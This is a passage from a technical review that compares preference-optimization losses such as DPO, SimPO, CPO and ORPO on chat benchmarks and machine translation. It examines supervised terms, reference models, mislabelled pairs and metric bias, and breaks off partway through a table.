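Most of the evidence comes from training on UltraFeedback and testing on two chat benchmarks. In AlpacaEval 2, a judge model (GPT-4 Turbo) compares the tested model's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4 Turbo's own answers, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins. A length-controlled version corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard works similarly, with 500 technical queries and an older GPT-4 as the opponent, but doesn't correct for length. Both benchmarks measure the judge's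 preferences, so errors the judge misses don't lower the score.

### The 2024 comparison

Meng and colleagues compared the losses on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each in two settings. In the base setting, they fine-tuned the pre-trained model on UltraChat, a set of about 200,000 conversations, and then ran preference training on UltraFeedback. In the instruct setting, they started from the developer's finished chat model and had it write five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt. They used PairRM, a small reward model, to pick the best and worst. They tuned each method's hyperparameters separately. Each cell below gives the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score, then the Arena-Hard score.

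| | Mistral base | Mistral instruct | Llama 3 base | Llama 3 instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4 / 1.3 | 17.1 / 12.6 | 6.2 / 3.3 | 26.0 / 22.3 |
| DPO | 15.1 / 10.4 | 26.8 / 16.3 | 18.2 / 15.9 | 40.3 / 32.6 |
| SimPO | 21.5 / 16.6 | 32.1 / 21.0 | 22.0 / 23.4 | 44.7 / 33.8 |
| CPO | 9.8 / 6.9 | 23.8 / 22.6 | 10.8 / 5.8 | 28.9 / 28.8 |
| ORPO | 14.7 / 7.0 | 24.5 / 20.8 | 12.2 / 10.8 | 28.5 / 25.8 |

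(For CPO on the base models, another table in the same paper has slightly different figures, including 12.3 and 11.6 for Llama. They don't change the AlpacaEval ranking of DPO and SimPO above CPO.)

On AlpacaEval 2, the losses without a supervised term (SimPO and DPO) beat those with one (CPO and ORPO) in all four settings, though DPO's lead over ORPO on Mistral base is tiny. Having a reference model doesn't predict the ranking, since SimPO, CPO and ORPO all lack one, yet SimPO comes first and the other two come last. The clearest exception to the supervised-term pattern is Arena-Hard on Mistral instruct, where CPO comes first and DPO last. CPO's answers in that setting were about 50% longer than SimPO's, and Meng and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard favours long answers.

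### Changing one thing at a time

These losses differ in too many ways for the table to show the effect of the supervised term alone, but some of the paper's smaller experiments come closer to isolating each design choice.

Apart from tuning, DPO with length averaging and SimPO with its margin set to zero differ only in whether they use a reference model, so comparing them helps isolate its effect. That effect was large in both settings tested. Using the reference model raised the score from 16.8 to 21.0 on Mistral base but lowered it from 30.9 to 21.7 on Mistral instruct.

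Length averaging matters at least as much. Without it, SimPO's score fell from 21.5 to 11.9 on Mistral base and from 32.1 to 19.1 on Mistral instruct. SimPO without averaging is CPO's contrastive term plus a margin, so it is a fairer comparison with CPO than full SimPO is. CPO scored 9.8 and 23.8 in the same two settings, slightly worse than this version in the first and clearly better in the second. Much of CPO's deficit against full SimPO may therefore come from its lack of length averaging.

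Meng and colleagues tested the supervised term directly by adding it to SimPO. They used Llama 3 instruct, with pairs ranked by a better reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, the model scored 26.0 before preference training, 53.7 after SimPO and 41.4 after SimPO with the supervised term, so the term removed nearly half of the improvement. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the term helped. The model scored 68.7 before preference training, 55.7 after SimPO and 64.1 after SimPO with the supervised term, so the term prevented about two thirds of the drop.

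Both results make sense if the supervised term keeps the model close to its starting point. In the instruct setting, the chosen responses are the model's own samples, so imitating them changes it little. It then gains less from the comparison and forgets less of what it knew. CPO and ORPO, which include a supervised term by design, show a similar pattern. With the original PairRM pairs, Llama 3 instruct scored 49.8 on GSM8K after DPO and 50.7 after SimPO, but 67.4 after CPO and 64.6 after ORPO. The pattern isn't universal, as ORPO did worse than DPO on Mistral instruct (36.9 against 40.3). Still, removing the term because the chosen answers may be wrong gives up some protection against forgetting.

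### ORPO without its supervised term

Gorbatovski and colleagues ran a more controlled test on ORPO. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback with the full ORPO loss, starting either from the pre-trained model or from a version already fine-tuned on the same dataset. They also trained the fine-tuned version on ORPO's contrastive term alone, without the supervised term.

| Starting model | Loss | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | Arena-Hard |
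|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | ORPO | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| Fine-tuned | ORPO | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| Fine-tuned | ORPO's contrastive term alone | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| Fine-tuned | DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |

The second and third rows differ in the supervised term and, because they were tuned separately, in the learning rate. Removing the term nearly doubled both scores and made ORPO roughly as good as DPO. The better model had also gone through a full round of SFT first, so the harm came from continuing to imitate during preference training, not from imitation itself. When ORPO was trained from the pre-trained model, the best weight on the contrastive term was $\lambda = 1$, the largest tried and at least four times what Hong and colleagues used for their main models.

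ORPO's supervised term lowered chat scores by about ten points on data where the chosen responses were mostly good. If ORPO trails DPO by a similar amount on data where many chosen responses are wrong, those errors may not be the cause.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also gave ORPO a $\beta$, which the original lacks. The contrastive term becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \text{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \text{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

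Changing $\lambda$ scales the contrastive gradient from every pair by the same factor, whereas $\beta$ also sets how fast that gradient fades as the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. With a small $\beta$, a pair keeps contributing long after the model ranks it correctly. Tuning $\beta$ raised ORPO's length-controlled score by 3.46 points on Llama 3.1 8B. It raised the win rate by 7 points on an easier task, summarizing Reddit posts with a 3-billion-parameter model. Comparisons that use ORPO as published therefore understate what its contrastive term can do.

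### Pairwise and pointwise losses

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight losses on equal terms by making SFT a separate stage and tuning $\beta$ for every method. DPO, SimPO, ORPO's contrastive term and IPO (a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap) are pairwise, meaning they depend only on the gap between the two responses' scores. The other four are pointwise, meaning they push the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down separately, whatever the gap between them.

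On Llama 3.1 8B, the four pairwise losses scored between 19.0 (DPO) and 21.5 (SimPO) on Arena-Hard, and the four pointwise losses scored between 13.5 and 17.3. If the grouping made no difference, the pairwise losses would take the top four places with probability 1/70, or 0.014, because there are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four. The paper reports this p-value for every benchmark score at this model size. Mistral 7B showed the same split. With a 3-billion-parameter model the results were mixed, and on the Reddit task nearly every method won over 90% of comparisons.

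Losses that scored responses against a reference model did not do consistently better or worse than losses that scored them by their odds. A reference model did seem to help when the SFT stage was very short. With only 1% to 5% of UltraChat used for SFT, DPO and IPO did better than SimPO and ORPO, but every method reached at least 95% of its full-data score once SFT used about 10%.

The pairwise result bears on the supervised term because of one of the pointwise losses, aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT). Its preference term is $-\log \sigma(\log \text{odds}(y_w)) - \log \sigma(-\log \text{odds}(y_l))$. The sigmoid of a log-odds is just the probability again, so with $p_w$ and $p_l$ as the length-averaged likelihoods this simplifies to

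$$-\log p_w - \log(1 - p_l)$$

The first part of the ASFT loss trains the model to imitate the chosen response, and the second trains it to make the rejected response less likely. The loss doesn't compare the two responses. ASFT had the lowest Arena-Hard score of the eight methods on Llama 3.1 8B.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because a pointwise loss takes up capacity that the model could have used for harder pairs. The scores of all responses to a prompt can rise or fall together without changing which response wins. A pairwise loss is unaffected by such a shift, because its pushes on the two scores cancel exactly. A pointwise loss is affected, and it also keeps pushing on pairs the model has already learned. This would explain why the gap appears mainly on tasks of medium difficulty, since the model has capacity to spare on easy tasks and neither kind of loss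 works well on very hard ones. The paper supports this explanation with controlled experiments but presents it as a hypothesis. If it is right, adding a supervised term to DPO or SimPO should also take up capacity, since that term keeps pushing after the model has learned the ranking.

### DPO with a supervised term

Cho and colleagues varied the supervised weight $\alpha$ only in loss plots for a single pair with made-up probabilities. They trained real models only with $\alpha = 1$, so the plots don't show how changing $\alpha$ affects trained models.

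In their most extreme run, Cho and colleagues trained Qwen 0.5B for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback, a few hundred pairs. Under DPO, both the chosen and the rejected responses became less likely. Under DPO+NLL, the chosen responses approached a probability of 100% and the rejected ones approached 0%, as the three-answer example predicts. But the supervised term didn't keep the model near its reference. The KL divergence from the reference, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities, was 372 for DPO and 347 for DPO+NLL. When asked to solve $X^2 + 3 = 12$, the DPO model repeated the equation over and over. The DPO+NLL model wrote a long chain of meaningless fractions, even though it had memorized the chosen responses almost perfectly.

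With normal amounts of training, the supervised (NLL) term made little difference. On IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers follow explicit instructions, Qwen2.5 0.5B scored 25.3 after DPO, 26.0 after DPO+NLL and 25.8 after ORPO. Qwen2.5 7B scored 72.7 after DPO and 73.5 after DPO+NLL. In a separate experiment on a reasoning dataset, the 0.5B model scored 27.5 on GSM8K after DPO and 26.9 after DPO+NLL. Each score comes from a single run, so these differences are too small to mean much.

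*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* reports much worse results for the same combination, which it calls DPO+SFT. Three models were each trained on UltraFeedback for one epoch. The table gives their length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores, with the average change on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks in brackets.

| | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | OLMo 7B SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
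| Before preference training | 18.17 | 18.84 | 4.50 |
| DPO | 23.66 (−2.80) | 21.72 (−3.25) | 8.96 (−1.58) |
| SimPO | 26.34 (−3.27) | 26.74 (+1.14) | 5.15 (−0.73) |
| DPO+SFT | 20.11 (+3.88) | 4.12 (+0.53) | 2.69 (−4.89) |

DPO+SFT had a lower chat score than DPO on all three models, and it left two of them worse than before training. On Mistral it still improved the general benchmark scores, which fits the pattern of the supervised term protecting existing abilities. On OLMo it lowered both the chat score and the general benchmark scores.

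The Llama collapse is somewhat doubtful because the paper's tables disagree about DPO+SFT's score on AlpacaEval 1, an older version of the test. One lists 76.43 for Llama and another lists 93.52, which would put it above DPO. The paper also doesn't state the weight on the supervised term, which may have been too high. A separate measurement does suggest that the supervised term outweighed the preference comparison. The Llama model's implicit reward agreed with 74.7% of UltraFeedback's labels after DPO, but with only 37.7% after DPO+SFT, which is worse than guessing.

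The starting models may partly explain why the same supervised term had little effect for Cho and colleagues but did so much damage here. Cho and colleagues first fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the chosen responses, so the supervised term continued the same training. The Llama and Mistral models had gone through their developers' own training, and UltraFeedback dates from 2023, a year before Llama 3.1. Many of its chosen responses may be no better than what a model like that already writes. Neither paper tested this explanation, and it wouldn't account for OLMo, which was a weaker model to begin with.

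### Training without a reference model

SimPO has no anchor of either kind, and whether it drifted depended on the model and the learning rate. Meng and colleagues trained Llama 3 Instruct at three learning rates. At the lowest, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 26.0 to 38.8 and a maths benchmark score barely moved, from 78.5 to 77.9. At the highest, which was 2.5 times the lowest, the AlpacaEval 2 score reached 53.7, but the maths score fell to 57.4 and a general-knowledge score fell from 61.7 to 54.9. Gemma 2 9B showed no such trade-off. SimPO raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 51.1 to as much as 72.4, and its maths score stayed between 87.4 and 88.3 at every rate they tried.

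Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, offer a theory of what SimPO optimizes. They take DPO's derivation and replace its penalty for moving away from the reference model with a bonus for entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many responses. The remaining steps are the same as DPO's and give a contrastive loss that needs no reference model. SimPO's length averaging and margin don't follow from the theory, and they describe both as practical additions.

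They then tested the entropy bonus in online training, where the model keeps writing new answers and a separate reward model scores them. They used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, all three models overoptimized with the entropy bonus, raising the reward model's score in ways that made the summaries worse. Training with the usual KL penalty stayed stable at that rate. Lowering the rate to $10^{-7}$ fixed the problem for the smallest and largest models, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model failed to beat its starting point even at $5 \times 10^{-8}$. The smallest model did about as well without the bonus, so the bonus wasn't what stabilized it.

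A KL penalty grows as the model moves away from its reference, which pulls the model back. An entropy bonus rewards a response more as that response becomes less likely, so it doesn't counteract the drift. Çağatan and Akgün reversed the sign of the bonus, which prevented overoptimization in the smallest model but not in the 2.8-billion-parameter one. They ran each configuration only once, so some of the difference between model sizes may be chance.

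None of this is a failure of SimPO itself, which trains offline on a fixed set of pairs. Çağatan and Akgün accept that SimPO works well offline and conclude that a reference model is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent overoptimization there. When they trained Pythia 1B with DPO, the reference model's preference between the two responses, averaged over each batch, stayed within a narrow range, so it acted roughly like a fixed margin such as SimPO's. The risk is probably greater when a model labels its own new answers over several rounds, because that is closer to online training.

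### Mislabelled pairs

The case for expecting a difference between losses is stronger for mislabelled pairs. A reference-free loss gives extra weight to those that the model ranks correctly, as the previous section showed, and one can work out what this does at a given error rate. In the earlier example, the model gives the better response a probability of 0.6 and the worse one 0.1, a ratio of 6 to 1. Suppose that one in ten pairs like this has its labels swapped. If $u$ is $\beta$ times the better response's lead in log-probability, the average reference-free loss without a margin is

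$$-0.9 \log \sigma(u) - 0.1 \log \sigma(-u)$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(u) = 0.9$, or $e^u = 9$. With $\beta = 2$, that means a ratio of 3 to 1. So training on labels that are 90% correct would make the model less sure of an answer it already had right. SimPO's margin of 1 moves the balance to about 4.7 to 1, still short of where the model started. For DPO, $u$ counts only the lead gained since training began, so the same labels would take the ratio from 6 to 1 up to 18 to 1.

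This depends heavily on $\beta$. At CPO's usual value of 0.1, the contrastive term doesn't balance until the ratio reaches $9^{10}$, over three billion to one, so the errors would hardly limit the ratio. CPO's supervised term would limit it much sooner, because imitating labels that are right nine times in ten leads to a ratio of 9 to 1.

None of the comparisons in this section ran the obvious experiment, which is to swap the labels on a known share of pairs and train a model with each loss on the result. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* cites two versions of DPO designed to tolerate noisy labels, rDPO and ROPO, but these don't show whether noisy labels harm ORPO, CPO or SimPO more.

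Meng and colleagues ranked Llama 3 instruct's answers with PairRM, then repeated the experiment with ArmoRM, a stronger reward model. This change of annotator is the closest thing to a test of whether bad labels hurt reference-free losses most. If they do, those losses should improve most when ArmoRM supplies the labels.

| | AlpacaEval 2 with PairRM | AlpacaEval 2 with ArmoRM | Gain | Gain without length control | Gain on Arena-Hard |
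|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3 | 48.2 | +7.9 | +9.6 | +2.6 |
| SimPO | 44.7 | 53.7 | +9.0 | +7.0 | +2.7 |
| CPO | 28.9 | 34.1 | +5.2 | +4.2 | +2.1 |
| ORPO | 28.5 | 38.1 | +9.6 | +6.4 | +2.4 |

The results don't support the prediction. SimPO and ORPO gained slightly more than DPO on the length-controlled score, but DPO gained the most without length control, and all four gained about the same on Arena-Hard. Each AlpacaEval score has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so a difference of one or two points between gains could easily be noise.

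They don't refute it either. The paper doesn't report how often either reward model picks the worse answer. Switching reward models can correct swapped labels, but it can also select a different pair from the five samples, and ArmoRM's choices may be closer to the judge's. SimPO's $\beta$ also changed from 2.5 to 10, and its margin from 1.4 to 3.

The effect may also be smaller on real responses than in the one-token example, because SimPO averages log-probability over tokens, and the average may differ little between two fluent answers to the same prompt. Suppose the better answer leads by 0.1 per token. With $\beta = 2$ and a margin of 1, SimPO's gradient is scaled by 0.77 if the pair is mislabelled and by 0.69 if it is correct. CPO sums the log-probabilities, so over 300 tokens the lead becomes 30, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the factors are 0.95 for a mislabelled pair and 0.05 for a correct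 one.

By that reasoning, bad labels should affect CPO's contrastive term far more than SimPO's, yet CPO gained the least from better labels. This may be because CPO's supervised term has at least ten times the weight of its contrastive term, and here it trains the model to imitate one of its own five samples whichever response is labelled as preferred. A swapped label would do more damage if the two responses came from different writers and one was much worse than the other.

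## Translation: CPO and imperfect human references

Xu and colleagues proposed CPO because SFT trains a model to copy the flaws in human translations. CPO's supervised term also trains the model to imitate a translation, but usually not the human one. Whether this solves the problem depends on how good that other translation is.

### Flaws in the human translations

The data come from FLORES-200, a benchmark with 2,009 sentences in each language. Xu and colleagues illustrate the flaws with a Chinese sentence meaning that Martelly has been selected for Haiti's Provisional Electoral Council for the fifth time in four years. The human reference (the translation treated as correct) is "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years," which leaves the abbreviation unexplained and omits Haiti. GPT-4 translated the whole sentence. ALMA-13B-LoRA, a translation model built on Llama 2, gave the council's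 full name but also left out Haiti.

The English "reference" in this example is actually the original, and the Chinese is the translation, because all the languages in FLORES-200 share the same English source sentences, as Xu, Murray and colleagues (2024) mention in *X-ALMA*. Michel Martelly was Haiti's president, so the original presumably means the fifth council formed under him. The Chinese translator seems to have misread it, and the two models then translated the misreading. Their versions are therefore less factually accurate than the reference, though closer to the Chinese. The pair is still bad training data, since a model that imitates the reference learns to drop information that the Chinese text contains.

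To check the whole dataset, Xu and colleagues used KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, two neural networks that predict how people would rate a translation without needing a human reference. KIWI-XXL scored ALMA's translation above the human reference for 73% of sentences translated into English, and XCOMET did so for 60%. For sentences translated from English, the figures were 42% and 35%. The direction of the original translation may explain part of this difference, because only the from-English references were translated from their source.

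In *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025), a human re-evaluation of FLORES+, a successor to the benchmark, also found flaws, with translations in four languages falling below the benchmark's reported quality standard.

### The best of three translations

For each source sentence, Xu and colleagues took the human reference, a GPT-4 translation and a translation by ALMA, the model they were about to train. They averaged the two metrics' scores for each translation, made the highest-scoring one the chosen response and the lowest the rejected one, and discarded the third. Translations between English and five other languages, in both directions, gave about 20,000 preference pairs. They also added a small set of human-labelled pairs, which made almost no difference.

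This removes many bad references, but when all three translations are flawed, the best of them still becomes the chosen response. ALMA's own translation is one of the three, so the chosen response never scores below it. By these metrics, the supervised term never trains the model towards a translation worse than its own.

The guarantee depends on how accurate the metrics are. In *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics*, Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues (2024) had professional linguists rate translations from five systems, with 200 source sentences in each of two directions. CPO's combination of metrics picked a translation that the linguist rated best (or joint best) 45.5% of the time from English to German and 46.6% from Chinese to English. Their counts imply that a random pick would have succeeded about 26% and 39% of the time, respectively. From Chinese, always picking Google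 Translate would have done better than the metrics, succeeding about 57% of the time. The choices were hard because all the systems were strong, but the candidates in CPO's data are often close too. *M²PO* (2025) adds that such metrics can favour fluency over faithfulness, in which case a smooth translation with an omission could score higher than a clumsy complete one.

### What the derivation assumes

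Xu and colleagues justify CPO's uniform reference model with a theorem about an ideal policy, which matches the distribution of the preferred translations exactly. They show that if DPO used this policy as its reference model, its loss plus a constant would be at most CPO's contrastive term. Lowering the contrastive term would therefore lower an upper bound on this DPO loss.

The proof is short. For one pair, write $a = \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)^\beta$ and $b = \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)^\beta$ for the trained model, and $p$ and $q$ for the same quantities under the reference model. The DPO loss is then $-\log \frac{aq}{aq+bp}$. Adding $\log q$, which training can't change, gives the left-hand side below, and the right-hand side is CPO's contrastive term:

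$$\log \frac{aq + bp}{a} \;\le\; \log \frac{a + b}{a}$$

Xu and colleagues assume that the ideal policy gives the chosen translation probability 1, so $p = 1$. The inequality follows because $q$ is at most 1.

Taken literally, the assumption breaks the proof, because if the chosen translation has probability 1, every other translation has probability 0, so $q = 0$ and the constant $\log q$ is minus infinity. But the inequality holds without the assumption whenever $p$ and $q$ are positive and at most 1, which is true of any reference model that gives both translations some probability.

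So the bound still holds when the preferred data are flawed, but it holds equally for the starting model, a good translator and a terrible one. It therefore gives no reason to think that the uniform model is a good substitute for any of them. The bound can also be loose. If the starting model is the reference and gives both translations a log-probability of −30, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the right-hand side is 0.69 at the first step and the left-hand side is −2.31.

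The assumption matters more for the supervised term. Xu and colleagues require the trained model to stay close to the ideal policy in KL divergence. If the ideal policy always produces the chosen translation, this divergence reduces to $-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, which is the supervised term. If the assumption fails, the term still fits the model to the chosen translations, even though they aren't ideal. The derivation assumes that the chosen translation is the right target and can't be evidence that it is, so the case for the supervised term has to come from experiments.

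### What each part of the loss contributes

The table gives average scores for ALMA after training with each loss on the same pairs.

| | From English: KIWI-XXL | From English: XCOMET | Into English: KIWI-XXL | Into English: XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 82.66 | 92.76 | 81.50 | 86.74 |
| SFT | 82.42 | 92.54 | 81.99 | 88.40 |
| DPO | 82.07 | 92.25 | 81.36 | 86.58 |
| DPO with supervised term | 84.74 | 93.53 | 82.42 | 89.05 |
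| CPO | 85.74 | 94.05 | 82.43 | 89.11 |

When translating from English, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference learning each failed alone but worked well together. Adding the supervised term raised DPO's KIWI-XXL score by 2.67 points, and dropping the reference model raised it by another point. When translating into English, SFT alone achieved about half of CPO's gain on KIWI-XXL and 70% on XCOMET, while dropping the reference model made almost no difference. In another ablation, which Xu and colleagues show only as a graph, training on either part of CPO's loss alone did worse than training on both.

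Agrawal and colleagues found much the same with another model, TowerInstruct-7B, and a dataset without human references. CPO and DPO with a supervised term scored within 0.1 points of each other on COMET, another neural metric, in both translation directions. Plain DPO improved the scores less and made both the chosen and the rejected translations less likely.

On these data, the supervised term helped even though some of the translations it reinforced were flawed. But imitation doesn't explain most of CPO's gain in translating from English. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues kept the chosen translations but replaced each rejected one with a copy of the chosen one, damaged by deleting and swapping words at random. The gain on KIWI-XXL shrank from 3.08 points to 0.47. The model was still imitating the same translations, but the rejected ones were no longer plausible alternatives.

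Human raters confirmed that CPO improved the model. Four bilingual speakers rated English translations of 400 Chinese sentences on a scale from 0 to 6, and the average rose from 4.86 before CPO to 5.16 after it. The CPO model's translation was better for 37.5% of sentences, the earlier model's was better for 22.2%, and the rest were ties. The raters didn't score the SFT or DPO models, so we can't tell from the ratings which part of the loss caused the improvement.

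### Choosing and scoring with the same metrics

KIWI-XXL and XCOMET determined which translations were preferred and also scored the trained models. CPO may therefore have trained ALMA to produce translations that these metrics score too highly.

Besides the human ratings, Xu and colleagues offer other evidence against metric bias as the explanation for CPO's gain. When they rebuilt the pairs with XCOMET alone, the KIWI-XXL score for translation from English still rose to 85.43. Scores on BLEURT, a metric from a different family, also rose by about a point for translation from English and slightly less for translation into English. The researchers also argue that if metric bias explained the gain, SFT and DPO should have gained too, since they trained on the same pairs.

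The last argument is weak, because a loss that better optimizes a preference also better optimizes for its biases. The check with other metrics is better but not decisive. In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) had a model generate 20 candidate translations and used a metric to select one. Selecting with BLEURT inflated COMET scores too, probably because the two metrics have similar training data and architectures. But they didn't test CPO, and the distortion was milder when they used metrics only to filter training data, which is closer to what CPO does.

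Some evidence suggests that the metrics overrated the finished model. For Chinese to English, the CPO-trained ALMA scored nearly the same as GPT-4 on Xu and colleagues' metrics. On a later test set for the same direction, Agrawal and colleagues' linguist gave ALMA an average of 66 out of 100 and GPT-4 an average of 79. From English to German, the gap was only three points and wasn't statistically significant.

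Agrawal and colleagues also found that a model can learn patterns from CPO's data. GPT-4 wrote about 45% of the chosen translations, and chosen translations were longer on average than rejected ones. When they trained TowerInstruct-7B on these pairs with CPO, its translations became significantly longer. Length isn't an error in itself, but the model would presumably learn a systematic error from a dominant source in the same way.

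### When the human translation is always chosen

CPO's selection procedure avoids many of the imperfect human references that prompted the method. In *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024) instead fixed the source of the chosen response. Using CPO's data, code and starting model, they built one dataset in which the chosen response always came from ALMA, one in which it was always the human reference, and one in which it always came from GPT-4. The rejected response had to have a lower XCOMET score than the chosen one, and they dropped sentences where no candidate did, so every pair was correctly labelled by that metric. The table gives XCOMET scores.

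| Source of the chosen response | Into English: SFT | Into English: CPO | From English: SFT | From English: CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA itself | 88.17 | 87.94 | 91.94 | 91.75 |
| Human reference | 88.04 | 81.95 | 92.35 | 86.97 |
| GPT-4 | 89.81 | 89.69 | 91.96 | 90.50 |

Before training, ALMA scored 87.80 into English and 91.91 from English. SFT on the human references therefore did no harm by this measure, while CPO on the same pairs lowered the scores by five to six points. The supervised term alone can't explain that drop, because it is the only term SFT uses.

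The CPO model also doesn't seem to have copied the human translators. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also measured chrF, which counts the letter sequences that a translation shares with the human reference in the test set. For translation into English, chrF fell from 58.5 to 48.8, whereas copying the translators' style should have raised it.

A likely explanation is that every chosen response in this dataset was human and every rejected one was machine-made. Training can then lower the contrastive loss by making anything typical of machine translation less likely, including much that is correct. The results fit this explanation when Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues chose responses by score again, without the human references. For translation into English, CPO's XCOMET score hardly changed (89.91 compared with 89.95). For translation out of English, its chrF rose from 47.7 to 50.7, above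 the starting model's 49.5.

The large difference between CPO and SFT here is still surprising. In CPO's published formula, the supervised term has at least ten times the weight of the contrastive term, so the two methods should behave similarly. CPO's code may explain the difference. Standard software functions for the supervised loss average over tokens by default. If CPO's code does this, the supervised term has a weight of only 0.025 on a 40-token translation, half the contrastive term's starting weight of 0.05.

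In *X-ALMA*, Xu and colleagues also always used the human reference as the chosen response and the translation from the model being trained as the rejected one. They did this to avoid using the same metrics for selection and evaluation, and acknowledge that it adds noise. If the model often beats the reference, as ALMA did when translating into English, many of these pairs are mislabelled. For languages with plenty of training data, they added pairs in which the chosen response was GPT-4o's revision of the model's translation. The table gives their scores on XCOMET-XL, a smaller version of XCOMET, for a group of six languages including Finnish, Japanese and Chinese.

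| | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 80.3 | 77.4 |
| DPO | 51.1 | 64.6 |
| SimPO | 1.5 | 8.9 |
| DPO with supervised term | 80.0 | 77.4 |
| SimPO with supervised term | 78.7 | 76.5 |
| CPO | 79.9 | 77.0 |
| ORPO | 75.9 | 70.8 |
| ARPO | 81.3 | 78.4 |

Without a supervised term, DPO did badly and SimPO produced almost nothing usable. Adding the term brought both roughly back to the starting model's performance. That model had already gone through SFT on the same references, so the term mostly kept it from changing.

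Xu and colleagues call this failure over-rejection. The two translations in a pair often differ by only a few words, so lowering the probability of the rejected one also lowers the probability of most words in the chosen one. Their loss, ARPO, is CPO with a smaller weight on the rejected translation when the model gives the two translations similar average log-probabilities. It was the only loss that improved on the starting model in both translation directions.

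SimPO's score probably makes it look weaker than it is. Xu and colleagues report using $\beta = 0.1$ for all their preference training, while SimPO's usual value is 2 or more. Because SimPO averages over tokens, a $\beta$ of 0.1 means the push to separate the two answers barely weakens until a typical chosen token is thousands of times as probable as a typical rejected one.

### Corrections to an older system's translations

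Translation companies can also use human editors' corrections to the output of earlier systems as chosen responses. *Tower+* (2025) describes training on such post-edits, among other preference data, and reports that DPO improved translation little or not at all compared with SFT.

Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026), in *StalePO*, study what happens when a new model already translates better than the old corrections it is trained on. At Amazon, they trained GPT-OSS 120B, a large open-weight model, to translate from English to Hindi. The chosen response was an editor's correction of an older system's translation, and the rejected response was the uncorrected version. They call a pair stale when the correction is worse than the new model's own translation in most respects but better in a few, such as following the company's style guide.

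They assert that the corrections are worse overall but don't score them. Instead, they measure differences in wording. Turning the older system's translation into the correction takes about 0.43 edits per word, compared with 0.52 for the new model's translation. This shows that editors kept much of the old wording, but it isn't evidence about quality.

The main test counts how many translations pass seven checks, including accuracy, fluency, terminology and style. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the judge. The table gives the change from the starting model in percentage points.

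| | All seven checks | Style | Fluency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +1.8 | +2.0 | +12.1 | +1.5 |
| DPO | −0.4 | +1.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| StalePO | +14.9 | +20.9 | +16.5 | −5.4 |

SFT made the model imitate the editors. On test sentences, its BLEU score, which measures word overlap with their corrections, rose by 8.4 points. The share of translations passing every check rose by only 1.8 points, and terminology got worse by 3.3 points. Still, fluency improved a lot and accuracy improved slightly, so imitating supposedly inferior translations did more good than harm.

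Dhaipule and colleagues call CPO "directly harmful in our setting", but they didn't train a model with CPO, ORPO or SimPO. Instead, they treat SFT as an extreme case of CPO. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that SFT and CPO differed by about six points when translating into English, with the same human references as chosen responses, which is evidence against this substitution.

StalePO keeps the reference model and replaces imitation of the chosen response with an anchor to the model's own translation. If $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the rewards that DPO assigns to the two responses, each with an added token-by-token measure of drift from the reference model, the loss is

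$$\sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l) + \lambda \max\!\big(0,\ \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_b \mid x)\big)$$

where $y_b$ is a translation that the model wrote before training. At the first step, the two pushes on the chosen response cancel and only the rejected response becomes less likely. As the gap grows, the loss pushes the chosen response down too. The last term acts only if the model's own earlier translation becomes less likely than it was at the start.

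Without the anchor and the drift measure, the share of translations passing every check rose by only 0.6 points. Adding the anchor raised the gain to 7.4 points, and adding the drift measure raised it to 14.9. Professional translators who checked 2,000 segments found a gain of 13.8 points. They also found that accuracy fell by 3.5 points, mostly because of minor cases of untranslated text.

The Hindi data favoured this approach because Dhaipule and colleagues kept only corrections that improved style or punctuation. With unfiltered Turkish corrections, StalePO gained 4.6 points and DPO again gained nothing.

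## Answers from weaker models: SFT, DPO and SimPO

Unlike Dhaipule and colleagues, Geng and colleagues measured how weak their chosen responses were. In most of their pairs, both responses came from models that score near or below the student, which is the model being trained. They wanted to test what they call the delta learning hypothesis, the claim that the student can still learn from the comparison between two weak responses.

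### Imitating weak responses or comparing them

UltraFeedback contains responses from models of very different strengths. Geng and colleagues removed every response from a model rated above 1100 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from anonymous models. The strongest remaining model was Vicuna-33B. They trained two Llama 3 models, rated 1103 and 1176, either by SFT on the chosen responses or by DPO on the pairs. The averages below cover eight benchmarks.

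| | Llama 3.2 3B: average | Llama 3.1 8B: average | 8B: AlpacaEval 2 | 8B: MATH | 8B: coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.8 | 63.9 | 24.9 | 43.0 | 81.6 |
| SFT | 54.0 | 56.1 | 8.9 | 34.6 | 80.8 |
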